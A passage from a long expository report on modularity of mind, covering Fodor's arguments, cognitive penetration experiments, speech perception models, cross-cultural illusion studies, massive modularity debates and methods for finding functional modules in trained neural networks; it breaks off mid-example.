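Prinz cited phoneme restoration, in which listeners hear a speech sound that a cough has replaced, as evidence that thought influences perception. The listener's vocabulary alone can explain the case of "legislatures", but not a result that Richard and Roslyn Warren published in 1970. They played sentences such as "The *eel is on the axle", where the asterisk marks the missing sound. Listeners heard "wheel" when the last word was "axle" and "peel" when it was "orange". Both are English words, so the rest of the sentence must have made the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that context affects speech perception.

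One reply draws on Fodor's account of the lexicon. "Axle" is closely associated with "wheel", and "orange" with "peel", so activity could spread from one entry to another without any understanding of the sentence. The deciding word also comes after the gap, so the speech system cannot have used it when the cough arrived. The system may have kept several words as candidates until "axle" arrived, or listeners may have filled the gap in memory. A listener's report at the end of the sentence is compatible with all of these accounts.

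### Heavy balls, backpacks and dark rooms

The recent studies of vision also leave it unclear what a report measures. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein asked people to throw a ball at a target and then estimate its distance. People who threw a heavy ball gave larger estimates than those who threw a light one. The experimenters concluded that effort had made the target look farther away.

Firestone and Scholl point out that the throwers may only have judged the target to be farther away. After struggling to reach a target, a person might decide it must be more distant than it looks. Woods, Philbeck and Danoff tested this in 2009 by changing the instructions. They asked some people how far away the target visually appeared, and others how far away they felt it was once they took nonvisual factors into account. Effort increased the estimates only in the second group.

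A defender of the original study could object that telling people to report how the distance looks might lead them to correct for the effort they had just felt. But they would have to correct by about the right amount without knowing how large the effect was. It is simpler to suppose that the heavy ball never changed how the distance looked.

A study of dart throwing supports the same conclusion. People who threw badly gave smaller estimates of the target's size afterward. When the experimenters told throwers beforehand that the darts were faulty, performance no longer correlated with estimated size. These throwers could blame their misses on the darts instead of the target.

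In other experiments, people may be giving the answer they think the experimenter wants. One well-known study found that people who wore a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. When Frank Durgin and his colleagues gave wearers a cover story that the pack held equipment for monitoring them while they climbed, the effect disappeared. Among people who received no such story, only those who guessed the purpose of the experiment showed the effect.

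One of Firestone and Scholl's tests is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly long. An eye defect that stretched everything he saw would not explain this, though some people once thought it did, because it would also have stretched his view of the canvas and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied similar reasoning to a report that thinking about one's unethical actions makes a room look darker. In the original study, people rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl asked people to choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything people saw had darkened, the patches would have darkened too, and the choice would have stayed the same. People still chose a darker patch, so the effect cannot come from a general darkening of what they saw.

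### Memory and attention

Some effects that look perceptual may arise when people recognise what they have seen. One study reported that words to do with morality are easier to see than other words when flashed briefly. Firestone and Scholl suspected that the moral words were making one another easier to recognise, because words with related meanings prime each other in memory. They found a similar advantage for words about clothing, though nobody had proposed that perception is especially sensitive to clothing. Fodor also used priming to explain apparent effects of context on hearing.

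Of the alternative explanations Firestone and Scholl offer, attention is the hardest to assess. Golfers who putt well judge the hole to be larger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may happen because objects look larger and closer when people attend to them. Firestone and Scholl consider such an effect no more surprising than the darkness that follows when a person decides to close their eyes. The decision changes the input to vision but not how vision processes it.

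Comparing attention to an eye movement works well when attention selects a place. It works less well on the predictive account, which treats attention as an increase in the weight w given to some prediction errors, and so as a change in how the system uses evidence it already has. The two sides can therefore agree that a golfer's attention makes the hole look larger but disagree about whether a belief that directed that attention has penetrated perception.

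Firestone and Scholl claim that none of the hundreds of reported effects is compelling evidence for penetration. Their case is strongest where somebody has repeated an experiment with the right control, as with the ball, the backpack and the dark room. For many other studies, they argue only that a similar flaw could explain the result. This is a good reason to withhold belief in those effects, but it does not show that a flawed method produced each of them.

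### TRACE and Merge

Research on spoken words comes closer to testing the mechanism, because two detailed models of human listeners differ on one connection. James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman's TRACE (1986) has units for acoustic features, phonemes (individual speech sounds) and words. Units that fit the incoming sound become active and pass activity upwards, while rival units on the same level suppress one another. Active words also send activity back down to the phonemes they contain. For instance, after "Christma", the unit for "Christmas" boosts the unit for "s" before the listener has heard the final sound clearly.

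Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler proposed Merge in 2000, a model in which activity flows from phonemes to words but never back. A separate set of decision units combines information from both levels whenever the listener has to say which phoneme occurred. The word can therefore change the listener's answer without changing activity at the phoneme level.

Suppose a final sound lies exactly between "s" and "sh", so the phoneme level starts at 0.5 for each. After "Christma", TRACE might raise "s" to 0.8 at the phoneme level, while Merge would leave that level at 0.5 and produce 0.8 among the decision units. Under either model, a listener who has to name the sound will usually say "s".

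To tell the models apart, experimenters need a process that uses the phoneme level and does not depend on what the listener decides. Compensation for coarticulation may be such a process. How speakers make each sound depends partly on the sounds before and after it. After "s", which they make near the front of the mouth, a "k" comes out slightly more like a "t". Listeners allow for this, so they tend to hear a sound midway between "t" and "k" as "k" after an "s" and as "t" after a "sh".

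In 1988 Elman and McClelland used this tendency to test for feedback. They played the ambiguous sound at the end of "Christma" or "fooli", followed by a word that could be heard as "tapes" or "capes". Listeners heard "capes" more often after "Christma", just as they would after a clear "s". The word "Christmas" seemed to have changed activity at the phoneme level, which then affected how listeners heard the next word. TRACE predicts this result, whereas a model without feedback predicts that the ambiguous sound will have the same effect in both cases.

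But "s" is also more common than "sh" after the last vowel of "Christmas", and "sh" is more common after the last vowel of "foolish". Listeners could learn these patterns without consulting any word. In 1998 Mark Pitt and McQueen used "juice" and "bush", whose vowels do not favour either ending. As Merge predicts, the word still affected which final sound listeners reported, but not whether they reported a "t" or a "k" after it.

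Later experiments have produced conflicting results. James Magnuson and his colleagues found the effect in 2003 using words whose sound patterns predicted the opposite result. McQueen, Alexandra Jesse and Norris replied in 2009 that 16 practice trials had biased the listeners, and showed that the direction of the effect depended on whether the practice items were real words. In 2021 Sahil Luthra, Magnuson and others chose their materials after pilot tests and again found that words influenced compensation. The evidence has shifted towards feedback, but the earlier conflicting results give some reason for caution.

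Norris and his colleagues also objected on theoretical grounds that feedback adds no new information about the sound. A listener who has already combined the sound with knowledge of words in the best way therefore gains nothing from it. Feedback also risks counting the same evidence twice, as in the orchard example, where counting the setting twice made "bear" far too improbable. Supporters of TRACE respond with simulations in which the model recognises words in noise more accurately with feedback switched on. Both points can be true, because TRACE does not combine its information perfectly.

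If TRACE were correct, that alone would not refute Fodor, because he places the list of words inside the language system. It would show that knowledge of words can change how a listener processes sounds, not only how the listener answers. Showing that beliefs can do the same would require an equally specific experiment, using a listener's knowledge of orchards or axles in place of the word "Christmas".

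### The Müller-Lyer illusion across cultures

Slow influences on perception need a different kind of evidence. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits organised tests of several illusions on nearly 2,000 people in Africa, the Philippines, the United States and elsewhere. They measured the Müller-Lyer illusion by changing the lengths of the lines until people were equally likely to call either one longer. According to McCauley and Henrich, adults in Evanston, Illinois, saw the lines as equal only when one was about 19% longer than the other. The figure was 1% for San adults, hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert, and zero for Suku children in the Congo.

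Segall and his colleagues explained the differences with the "carpentered world" hypothesis, which holds that people who grow up among square rooms and buildings learn to see certain angles as corners in depth. A line with angles like those at the inside corner of a room then suggests a more distant edge. A more distant edge must be longer to take up the same space in the image, so the line looks longer.

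McCauley and Henrich concluded that most of the difference between societies must already be in place by about the age of 11, because the scores of children and adults from the same society were closely related (a correlation of 0.81). Nothing in the data suggests that an adult can lose the illusion by learning that the lines are equal, but the data do challenge Fodor's view that the system is innate and works alike in everyone. They add that Fodor might compare vision with language, where children's surroundings also have a lasting effect. Native speakers of Japanese, for example, have trouble telling an English "r" from an "l". Childhood experience could therefore shape a system that beliefs cannot change later.

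In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most participants in psychology studies. Some of the paper's evidence comes from guppies raised in a tank of gravel and plants. The fish learned to swim towards the longer of two lines for food, and when experimenters showed them the illusion, they swam to the line that people see as longer.

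They also cite a study of nine Indian children, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind with cataracts since early infancy. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and experimenters tested the children two days later, shortly after the eyepatch came off. All nine saw the illusion in every version. The illusion also occurs in touch. When blindfolded people ran a finger over raised lines, one line had to be about 1.3 times as long as the other to feel equal, almost the same ratio as in vision (1.28). Other studies found the illusion in people blind from birth.

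This evidence makes it very unlikely that anyone needs carpentered surroundings to experience the illusion. It is less informative about whether surroundings affect the illusion's strength. The test with the nine children, for instance, showed which line they thought was longer but did not measure the strength of the effect precisely.

Amir and Firestone therefore return to Segall's data. The Bété of the Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses and hardly saw the illusion, while the Zulu mostly lived in round ones and saw it slightly more than average. Segall's team also excluded many participants, in some groups more than half, because their answers looked confused. Including everyone would have brought the Zulu results closer to those of the Western groups. One tester admitted feeling an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

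McCauley and Henrich anticipated some of these worries. The testers knew the communities well, and the lines were printed in red and set apart from the black arrowheads so that nobody would include the arrowheads when judging length. McCauley and Henrich also cited W. H. R. Rivers, who had found similar differences around 1900. But Amir and Firestone note that in a later study by Rivers, the Urali and Sholaga of the Indian jungle showed a stronger illusion than English people did.

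The developmental findings fit neither side well. In most of the societies Segall studied, children were more susceptible to the illusion than adults. Fodor had assumed the opposite, but susceptibility should also increase with age if people acquire the illusion from years among square corners. The wider question of whether culture affects perception remains open, since recent tests in Namibia found large differences between rural and urban groups in how people see other figures. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, Segall's data are too inconsistent to justify how heavily later writers have relied on them.

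### Does influence reach the bottom?

Predictive processing seems to rule out encapsulation even without these experiments. If every level receives predictions from the one above, a belief at the top should affect the next level down, and so on down to the edges and sounds at the bottom. The philosopher Zoe Drayson argued in 2017 that this does not follow, because one level can influence a second, and the second a third, without the first influencing the third.

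Suppose someone glimpses an animal behind a fence, and a middle level assigns a probability of 0.6 to a spaniel, 0.3 to a terrier and 0.1 to a crow. The person then remembers that the neighbour breeds terriers, and the probabilities for the spaniel and the terrier swap. A lower level predicts only how many legs will appear. Its probability for four legs stays at 0.9, because both dogs have four. The belief changed the middle level but not the lower level's prediction, even though that prediction depends on the middle level.

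Predictive hierarchies can therefore contain parts that some beliefs do not affect, and Drayson concludes that they can be modular. Her argument does not guarantee that any particular part is unaffected in this way. If the person remembered instead that the neighbour's terrier had lost a leg, the lower level's expectation might well change.

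## The view that thought is modular too

Churchland and Prinz thought the systems Fodor called modules were not modular, while other critics thought more of the mind was modular than he claimed. From the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind as a product of natural selection, argued that reasoning and decision-making also depend on modules. Philosophers call this view massive modularity. Its defenders had to answer an argument in Fodor's 1983 book that no module could form beliefs.

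### Why belief seems to need the whole mind

Fodor modeled the everyday forming of beliefs, which he called belief fixation, on science. A scientist testing a theory and a person wondering whether it will rain both draw conclusions that their evidence supports but does not guarantee. Fodor thought that scientific confirmation has two special properties and that belief fixation shares them.

One property is isotropy. Belief fixation is isotropic if anything a person knows may bear on anything else. In Fodor's example, botany could constrain astronomy if we could find the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real case, from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, in which solar physics unexpectedly bore on evolutionary theory. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, which seemed too short a time for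 natural selection to produce the species we see. Physicists later discovered that nuclear fusion powers the sun and has kept it shining for billions of years, which is enough time for natural selection.

Belief fixation is also Quinean, after the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which means that the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. Suppose a man notices on a Sunday morning that his kitchen clock is an hour behind his phone. His oven clock is also an hour behind, and a friend has just arrived for lunch an hour before he expected her. If the clocks went forward overnight, that would explain all three facts, while a slow kitchen clock would explain only the first. The man can't tell that the clock change is the simpler hypothesis by examining it alone, because its simplicity depends on how it fits with his other beliefs.

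An input system, as Fodor describes it, computes c(h, e), the support that a small and fixed body of data e gives to a hypothesis h. Isotropy means that nobody can fix the limits of e in advance. The Quinean property adds a third term, so that the function becomes

c(h, e, B)

where B is everything the person believes. Fodor's argument then runs as follows:

1. Central systems fix belief.
2. Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
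3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out a process with these properties.
4. So no encapsulated system can fix belief.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So belief fixation is not modular, and neither are the central systems.

Step 3 is the hardest to deny, because a system that cannot access most of B cannot respond to properties of B as a whole. Fodor's opponents have therefore mostly attacked steps 2 and 5.

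### One thinker and the whole of science

Step 2 relies on the comparison with science. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that science is public, relies on books and diagrams, and changes over months or centuries, whereas a person often thinks without such help and reaches a conclusion within minutes. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, adds that histories of science leave out most of the false starts, so they make individual scientists look better at finding distant connections than they are.

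Fodor anticipated this objection and replied that the structure of human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker answers, rightly, that this misses the point, because the objection compares one mind with a whole community, not modern minds with older ones.

Fodor also doubted that rules of thumb could replace a wide search through what a person knows. Someone unsure whether to invest in potato futures might follow Jones's advice, but how far to trust Jones depends on as many other beliefs as the original question did. Pinker replies that this would be a problem only if people made such decisions reliably, and that real investors copy their neighbours, listen to a brother-in-law or believe a glossy brochure.

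Pinker is probably right about investors, but step 2 requires only that many kinds of information can affect people's beliefs, not that people reason well. An investor who relies on his brother-in-law may change his mind if he hears that the brother-in-law is bankrupt, or that a new potato blight has reached Idaho. Either fact can affect his beliefs once he sees the connection. By contrast, nothing he learns about the Müller-Lyer lines will make them look equal.

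### Fodor's pessimism about a science of thought

Fodor's own argument led him to expect little progress in explaining thought. He thought a science succeeds when its subject has simple parts that behave in isolation much as they do in place. A physiologist can study a heart on a laboratory bench because it goes on pumping there. Modules can be studied in this way, but an isotropic system cannot, since every part of it may depend on every other. Fodor did not expect brain research to help either, because if all information is available everywhere in a system, there is no reason for different functions to be in different places.

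Thought may not have to be modular for scientists to study it. Every part of the atmosphere can affect every other part, yet meteorologists can forecast tomorrow's weather because nearby air matters far more than distant air over a single day. Belief could be similar if inferences usually drew on a few closely related beliefs and only rarely on remote ones.

Pinker describes how small local steps could produce a result that depends on the whole. His example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see facing either of two ways. In a constraint satisfaction network, each unit stands for one interpretation of one detail, such as "this corner is nearer than that one". Units with compatible interpretations strengthen each other, and incompatible ones weaken each other. The network settles on one consistent cube, though no unit has access to the whole drawing. Pinker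 thinks beliefs could work the same way. A person thinking about liquid mercury might recall that water is liquid only at certain temperatures, and conclude that a metal need not be solid.

Such networks are a good answer to the claim that local steps can never respond to global properties. But they do not make thought modular in Fodor's sense, because any belief can influence any other through enough connections. Pinker does not claim to have a finished model of common sense, and he says it would be a "mug's game" to defend current models against all their shortcomings.

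### Massive modularity

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby believe that the mind contains many mechanisms, each evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. The best-known mechanism they propose detects cheats, people who take a benefit without giving something in return or meeting a requirement.

The evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to find out whether somebody has broken a rule. One version uses the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension". Each card describes one employee, with years of service on one side and pension on the other. Barrett and Kurzban report in *Modularity in Cognition* that people's choice of cards depends on whose side they take. Those who imagine being workers look for employers who withhold an earned pension, so they should check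 the cards for 15 years' service and for no pension. Those who imagine being employers look for workers who receive a pension they have not earned, so they should check the cards for shorter service and for a pension. Logically, only withholding an earned pension breaks the rule, but people in both roles seem to be looking for cheats.

A mechanism for detecting cheats would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the mechanism is separate from the rest of social thinking. A separate mechanism should sometimes fail on its own, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties.

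The anthropologist Dan Sperber has defended the view that the mind is modular "all the way down", though others who accept massive modularity allow for some exceptions. Sperber distinguishes a module's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to handle, from its actual domain, which includes anything else that activates it. The proper domain of a face-recognition module is human faces, but its actual domain might also include the front of a car.

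Pinker compares modules to bodily organs rather than to separate chips on a circuit board. Skin and blood are specialised but in contact with nearly everything else. Mental organs can also share materials. The concept of an artifact, for example, combines the idea of an object with the idea of somebody's goal.

Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation, meaning that each does a particular job and has features suited to it. Some modules may be encapsulated and others not. Barrett and Kurzban also distinguish the information a mechanism can reach from the information it can process. They borrow Pinker's example of an internet search engine, which can reach the entire internet but does only one thing with it.

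Barrett and Kurzban also argue that some encapsulation exists outside perception. People are reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, even though they know it is fudge. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich objected that people would eat it for a small payment, so the reaction cannot be impenetrable. Barrett and Kurzban reply that people happily eat ordinary fudge without being paid. If knowing it was only fudge had removed the disgust, nobody would need to pay them to eat the faeces-shaped kind. The reply is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that disgust persists despite one piece of knowledge, much as the Müller-Lyer illusion does.

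### Arguments from evolution

Carruthers gave the fullest defence of massive modularity in a 2006 book. His argument from design starts from the fact that evolution builds complex organisms through many small changes. If every change to one part disrupted all the others, improvements would almost never survive. Complex organisms therefore need parts that can change separately, and the same should be true of the mind.

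James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied that many traits cannot change separately. An animal could not easily evolve from two lungs to one, because the processes that produce two lungs depend on those that give the body matching left and right sides. Similar constraints seem to prevent one brain area from changing size as the brain grows while the others stay the same. If so, selection for one mental ability would often alter others too.

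Even if parts of the brain can evolve separately, the argument has another gap. *Evo Devo meets the mind* distinguishes developmental modules from functional and mental ones, and a part that develops independently need not work independently. Carruthers also requires that a module's inner workings be hidden from other systems. He argued that if another system could read those workings, any change to the module would require a change to that system. But a monitor could work the same way whatever it was monitoring, just as a thermometer can measure the temperature of many different engines.

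Cosmides and Tooby argue differently from evolution. Human ancestors had to find food, choose mates and avoid predators, and specialised mechanisms would solve these problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection should have favoured a mind full of them. Richard Samuels objected that a few general mechanisms might do just as well with a library of specialised programs. One good cook with fifty recipes can make the same dishes as fifty cooks who know one recipe each. We therefore can't infer how many mechanisms a mind has from its success at many different tasks.

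### The cost of consulting everything

Carruthers considers another argument more important, because it applies to every mental process. If the mind is a kind of computer, its calculations must be tractable, meaning that a brain can finish them with the time and energy it has. A system that had to consider all of a person's beliefs together would never finish. Ten beliefs can be combined in about 1,000 ways, and a hundred in more than 10³⁰. Carruthers concludes that each mental process must run without most of the information in the rest of the mind.

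This conclusion requires a weaker form of encapsulation than Fodor's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Carruthers came to distinguish two kinds of encapsulation. A system with narrow-scope encapsulation cannot use any outside information while it works, whereas one with wide-scope encapsulation may use some but not all of it. Fodor's definition of a module requires the narrow kind. If modules need only the wide kind, Fodor's argument against central modules fails at step 5, since a mechanism could draw on beliefs from many areas and still count as a module.

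But wide-scope encapsulation is a very weak requirement, since a reasoning system meets it if there is even one fact the system cannot access. Fodor could agree that such a system exists and still deny that it is a module in his sense, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

Samuels also denied that tractability requires even this much. A good search method can limit the amount of computation without making any belief inaccessible.

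*How Is Perception Tractable?* (Brooke-Wilson, 2023) takes the objection further, arguing that there is no compelling reason to think encapsulation even helps to explain why perception is tractable, because perception faces much harder computational problems than those created by access to information. If each edge in a line drawing with 30 edges could point either towards the viewer or away, the drawing would have about a billion possible interpretations before the system consulted a single belief. Closing the system off from the rest of the mind would not reduce that number. The system needs some way to avoid checking the interpretations one by one, and a similar method might keep a less isolated system tractable too.

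Finally, even if all mental processes have wide-scope encapsulation, it does not follow that they are all modules, because such encapsulation may be necessary for modularity without being sufficient.

### How information reaches the right module

Fodor later raised what he called the input problem. Suppose one module handles triangles and another handles squares. Something must send each shape to the right module, so it has to handle both. This sorting mechanism is therefore more general than the modules it serves. If two mechanisms do the sorting, something must sort the shapes between them, and the problem returns. Fodor concluded that a mind could not consist entirely of specialised mechanisms.

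H. Clark Barrett replied that no sorter is necessary. In a cell, many kinds of enzyme float among the same molecules. Each enzyme has a site with a particular shape and acts only on molecules that fit it, so nothing has to direct molecules to the right enzyme. Mental modules could work this way if perception put its results in a common pool and each module responded only to those that matched its template. Barrett and Kurzban offer a simpler comparison. Light and sound both reach the eyes and the ears, but each organ responds to only one of them.

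The enzyme model is convincing for triangles and squares, which differ in shape, but it is less clear how it would work for cheating. A broken promise, an unpaid debt and a person pushing into a queue look nothing alike, so a cheat detector could recognise them only if an earlier process had represented each one as an exchange. That process would need a lot of information about promises, money and queues. Barrett and Kurzban hold that modules select inputs by the form of a representation, but in this case producing a representation with the right form may be the hard part.

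A modular mind must also combine information from different areas. Carruthers proposes that language does this. One module might supply the sentence "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left", and another "The toy is by the blue wall". Because grammar lets a speaker insert one description into another, the language system can produce "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". The person can then say this sentence silently, hear it in imagination and so pass it back to all the modules.

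This gives a modular mind a way to form thoughts that no single module could form, but it does not explain how the mind picks which two of the thousands of available sentences are worth combining. Isotropy makes that choice difficult, because a useful sentence may be about almost anything.

### A word with several meanings

By this stage the word "module" had lost much of its original meaning. Fodor used it for an encapsulated mechanism, whereas Barrett and Kurzban use it for a specialised one. In his 2006 book Carruthers first dropped encapsulation, speed, shallow outputs and innateness from his definition, and later made domain specificity and a separate place in the brain optional as well. That left a module as a system that damage can impair separately and whose inner workings other systems cannot inspect.

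Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, argues that choosing the right list of features would not settle the matter. His example is Ken Cheng's work on rats. A rat that has lost its bearings in a rectangular box uses the shape of the box to work out where it is. Opposite corners have the same shape, so the rat confuses them, even when other cues would tell them apart. Cheng explained this with a module that uses only geometric information. If "module" simply means "encapsulated system", the explanation only restates the finding. Butterfill's point is that a theory of modules should explain why certain features occur together. This does not depend on Cheng's results, which other researchers have challenged.

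Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, conclude that the two sides have been talking past each other. They distinguish an intentional level of description, at which a person has beliefs and makes choices, from a functional level, at which there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. They argue that Fodor's modules make sense only at the intentional level, because he defines them by their isolation from a centre where everything the person knows comes together. No such centre exists at the functional level, where the "I" that seems to know everything is itself a collection of mechanisms, none of which has access to all the information in the mind. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where the claim that the mind consists of modules is "boringly axiomatic", since it means only that the mind consists of evolved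 mechanisms, their by-products and random noise.

Fodor would have agreed that this version of the claim is trivial. He took it for granted that minds have many functional parts and said he used "module" for something more controversial. But his version can also be stated in functional terms. Suppose a mind has 100 mechanisms, one of which can use information from three of the others and another from 95. Neither has access to everything, but the difference between them is large, and experimenters could detect it without assuming an inner self.

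Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, rejects the diagnosis for another reason. He argues that many people on both sides use "modularity" to mean domain specificity, not encapsulation or mere function. Barrett and Kurzban themselves call domain specificity a necessary consequence of specialisation, while Simon Reader and colleagues argue that primate intelligence is not modular in this sense. They disagree about a fact, namely whether the mind has any mechanisms that work on a broad range of information.

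Evolutionary theory alone cannot settle that question. Egeland illustrates this with a simple form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and the average then rises. The equation doesn't determine whether a useful mental mechanism handles one kind of problem or many. Barrett and Kurzban can avoid this objection by counting any restriction on the form of inputs as a domain. They count a basic rule of logic as domain-specific, for example, because it applies only to "if–then" statements. But the rule works on if–then statements about any subject, so most of their opponents would call it general.

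Egeland wants researchers to say which feature of modularity they mean and to test it. One relevant finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A general ability would explain this, but so would specialised mechanisms that share some parts, which Carruthers's definition allows. The correlation therefore counts against a mind of wholly separate modules, but not against every form of massive modularity.

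### Neural reuse

Brain research gives a reason to expect different tasks to share parts. Michael Anderson has argued that most regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, take part in tasks of very different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two examples. The fusiform face area, once thought to be only for recognising faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, which scientists associated with speech, also helps people recognise and imagine actions. Anderson calls this neural reuse, because circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose go on to serve others.

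Neural reuse is strong evidence against the seventh mark on Fodor's list, that each module has its own brain circuits. John Zerilli thinks it also threatens functional modules, because the parts of the brain that damage can separate look little like the modules psychologists describe. Anderson himself draws a narrower conclusion. A module's function and its access to information do not depend on where it is in the brain, just as two programs can run on one processor without opening each other's files. Two modules that shared all their tissue would fail together after any injury, even if neither could use the other's information.

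## Three answers for networks, and what each counts as a module

Anderson's work on neural reuse leaves open whether functions that share a brain region can still work separately. The same question arises for trained networks, where many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers disagree about what this implies.

### Separate parts, shared parts and separate directions

Some researchers expect trained networks to contain specialised groups of units or weights. One argument is that separation protects what a network has already learned. If addition and multiplication use different weights, more training on multiplication cannot spoil addition. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, list this as an advantage of separate modules. They also explain that a search among units could miss such modules, because one unit can carry signals for two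 tasks while different weights do the computing for each.

Others hold that networks compute with shared, overlapping parts and have no modules. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its final output, so it does not directly favour separate functions. Sharing is also efficient. An edge detector helps to recognise both cats and cars, and patterns across many units can represent more things than there are units, provided that only a few occur at once. Brain research offers some support, since scans of the human language network have not revealed small regions that reliably handle grammar but not word meaning, or the reverse. Beyond claiming that units have mixed roles, this position must hold that no reasonable way of dividing a network would let someone remove one function and spare another.

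A third group thinks that networks do have modules, but that these lie along directions that don't align with any single unit. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that critics have confused a claim about single units with a claim about the whole computation. Two functions may occupy separate subspaces of a layer's activity even if every unit takes part in both. Neuroscience gives a reason to take this seriously, since He and colleagues report that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how a system computes.

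These views conflict as general claims about networks, but each could be right about particular cases. A single network might do arithmetic in a dedicated group of units, separate grammar from meaning only along hidden directions, and recognise cats and dogs with the same components.

### Fodor's nine marks in a network

Fodor wrote his list of marks with organisms in mind, so each mark needs translating before anyone can look for it in a network. The translation below is this report's own.

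| Fodor's mark | What it would mean in a network | What a test could show |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The part contributes to one kind of input or task | Testable, by comparing its effects across tasks |
| Mandatory operation | The part runs whatever the instructions or the task | Very little, since most networks run every layer on every input |
| Limited central accessibility | Later parts receive the result but cannot use the steps that led to it | Testable, by checking whether the steps affect later processing or the model's reports |
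| Fast processing | The part finishes within a few layers | Very little, since the number of layers limits every computation |
| Informational encapsulation | Relevant information elsewhere in the network cannot change the part's output | Testable, by changing that information and nothing else |
| Shallow outputs | The part delivers a general description, such as "dog" | Partly testable, but the limit of "shallow" is unclear |
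| Fixed neural architecture | The part has its own units, weights or directions | Depends on which of these counts as a part |
| Characteristic breakdown | Removing the part harms one ability and spares others | Testable, by ablation |
| Characteristic development | The part exists before learning, or appears on a fixed schedule | Innateness mostly fails, since the weights start out random |

Standard networks meet the criteria of speed and mandatory operation almost automatically because they carry out the same sequence of steps for every input. There are exceptions, such as networks that send different inputs through different parts. Innateness also partly applies, since the builders choose the layout, which can favour some solutions over others, and repeated training runs might produce the same abilities in the same order.

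When engineers say "module", they often have only some of these marks in mind. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) cites Fodor in defining functional modularity as the presence of components with some independence and specialisation. The definition does not mention encapsulation, so a part that supports only grammar could meet it even if it draws on information from the whole network.

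### Clusters of weights

The simplest thing to look for is a structural module, a group of units more densely connected with one another than with the rest of the network. Researchers can measure this without knowing what any unit does. One measure is the normalised cut, which for a division into groups G₁ to Gₖ is

Ncut = cut(G₁)/vol(G₁) + … + cut(Gₖ)/vol(Gₖ)

Here cut(G) is the total strength of the connections between G and the other groups, ignoring the sign of the weights. The volume, vol(G), is the total strength of all connections to units in G, counting connections within G twice. A low value means the groups are well separated.

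Suppose a network has two groups, with connections of total strength 40 inside each and 20 between them. Each group has a cut of 20 and a volume of 2 × 40 + 20 = 100, so the normalised cut is 20/100 + 20/100 = 0.4. If the connections were independent of the groups, half of the total strength would run between the groups, and the normalised cut would be 1.

Soligo and colleagues start from a related measure, modularity (Q), which is the share of connection strength that lies within groups minus the share expected by chance. In the example, Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

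Soligo and colleagues found that a standard method for maximising Q works poorly on neural networks. Input units connect to almost everything in the next layer, and connections run only between neighbouring layers, so the method tends to cut a single pathway into pieces. They therefore also check whether the activity of the units in a group rises and falls together.

Even clear clusters may not correspond one-to-one with functions. Two tasks might share one densely connected group of units, or one task might depend on a few weights scattered through the network.

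### Masks and components of the weights

A functional module is a part that supports one function and can be removed with little harm to others. To find one, Csordás and colleagues first choose a function, such as addition. They then freeze a trained network's weights and train a mask, a list with a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to remove.

At the start, each weight has a high probability (0.9) of staying. Training rewards the masked network for adding correctly and penalises it for the weights it keeps, so the mask gradually removes weights that aren't needed for addition. The finished mask contains only ones and zeros because intermediate values would rescale the weights, which could change the function the network computes.

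The masked network should then be able to add but not multiply. The experimenters can also invert the mask, which removes the weights for addition and keeps the others. If the network can still multiply, the two functions use largely separate weights. This check is useful because a mask involves a separate choice for every weight, so masking could create a working adder that the full network never used.

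Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap between two tasks both as a fraction of all the weights the tasks use and as a fraction of the smaller task's weights. Suppose addition needs 100 weights and multiplication needs those 100 plus 200 others. The overlap is a third by the first measure and 100% by the second. Only the second measure shows that multiplication uses all of addition's weights.

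They also ask whether a network reuses a module when it has to perform the same function twice. A network that adds two separate pairs of numbers might instead learn two adders. Its parts would be specialised, since an experimenter could remove either adder without harming the other, but it would have learned the same function twice.

A mask treats each weight as entirely in or out. Another approach divides the weights themselves into components:

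W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

W stands for all the network's weights, and each P is a component with one number for every weight. The aim is to find components that are each simple, with only a few needed for any one input. A weight of 0.7 might consist of 0.5 from a component for addition and 0.2 from one for multiplication. Both functions would use that weight, but an experimenter could still subtract one component and leave the other.

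### Removing a unit and removing a direction

A layer of two units is enough to show how modules could lie along directions. Suppose one later part of the network needs a signal a for arithmetic, and another needs a signal b for grammar. The units hold

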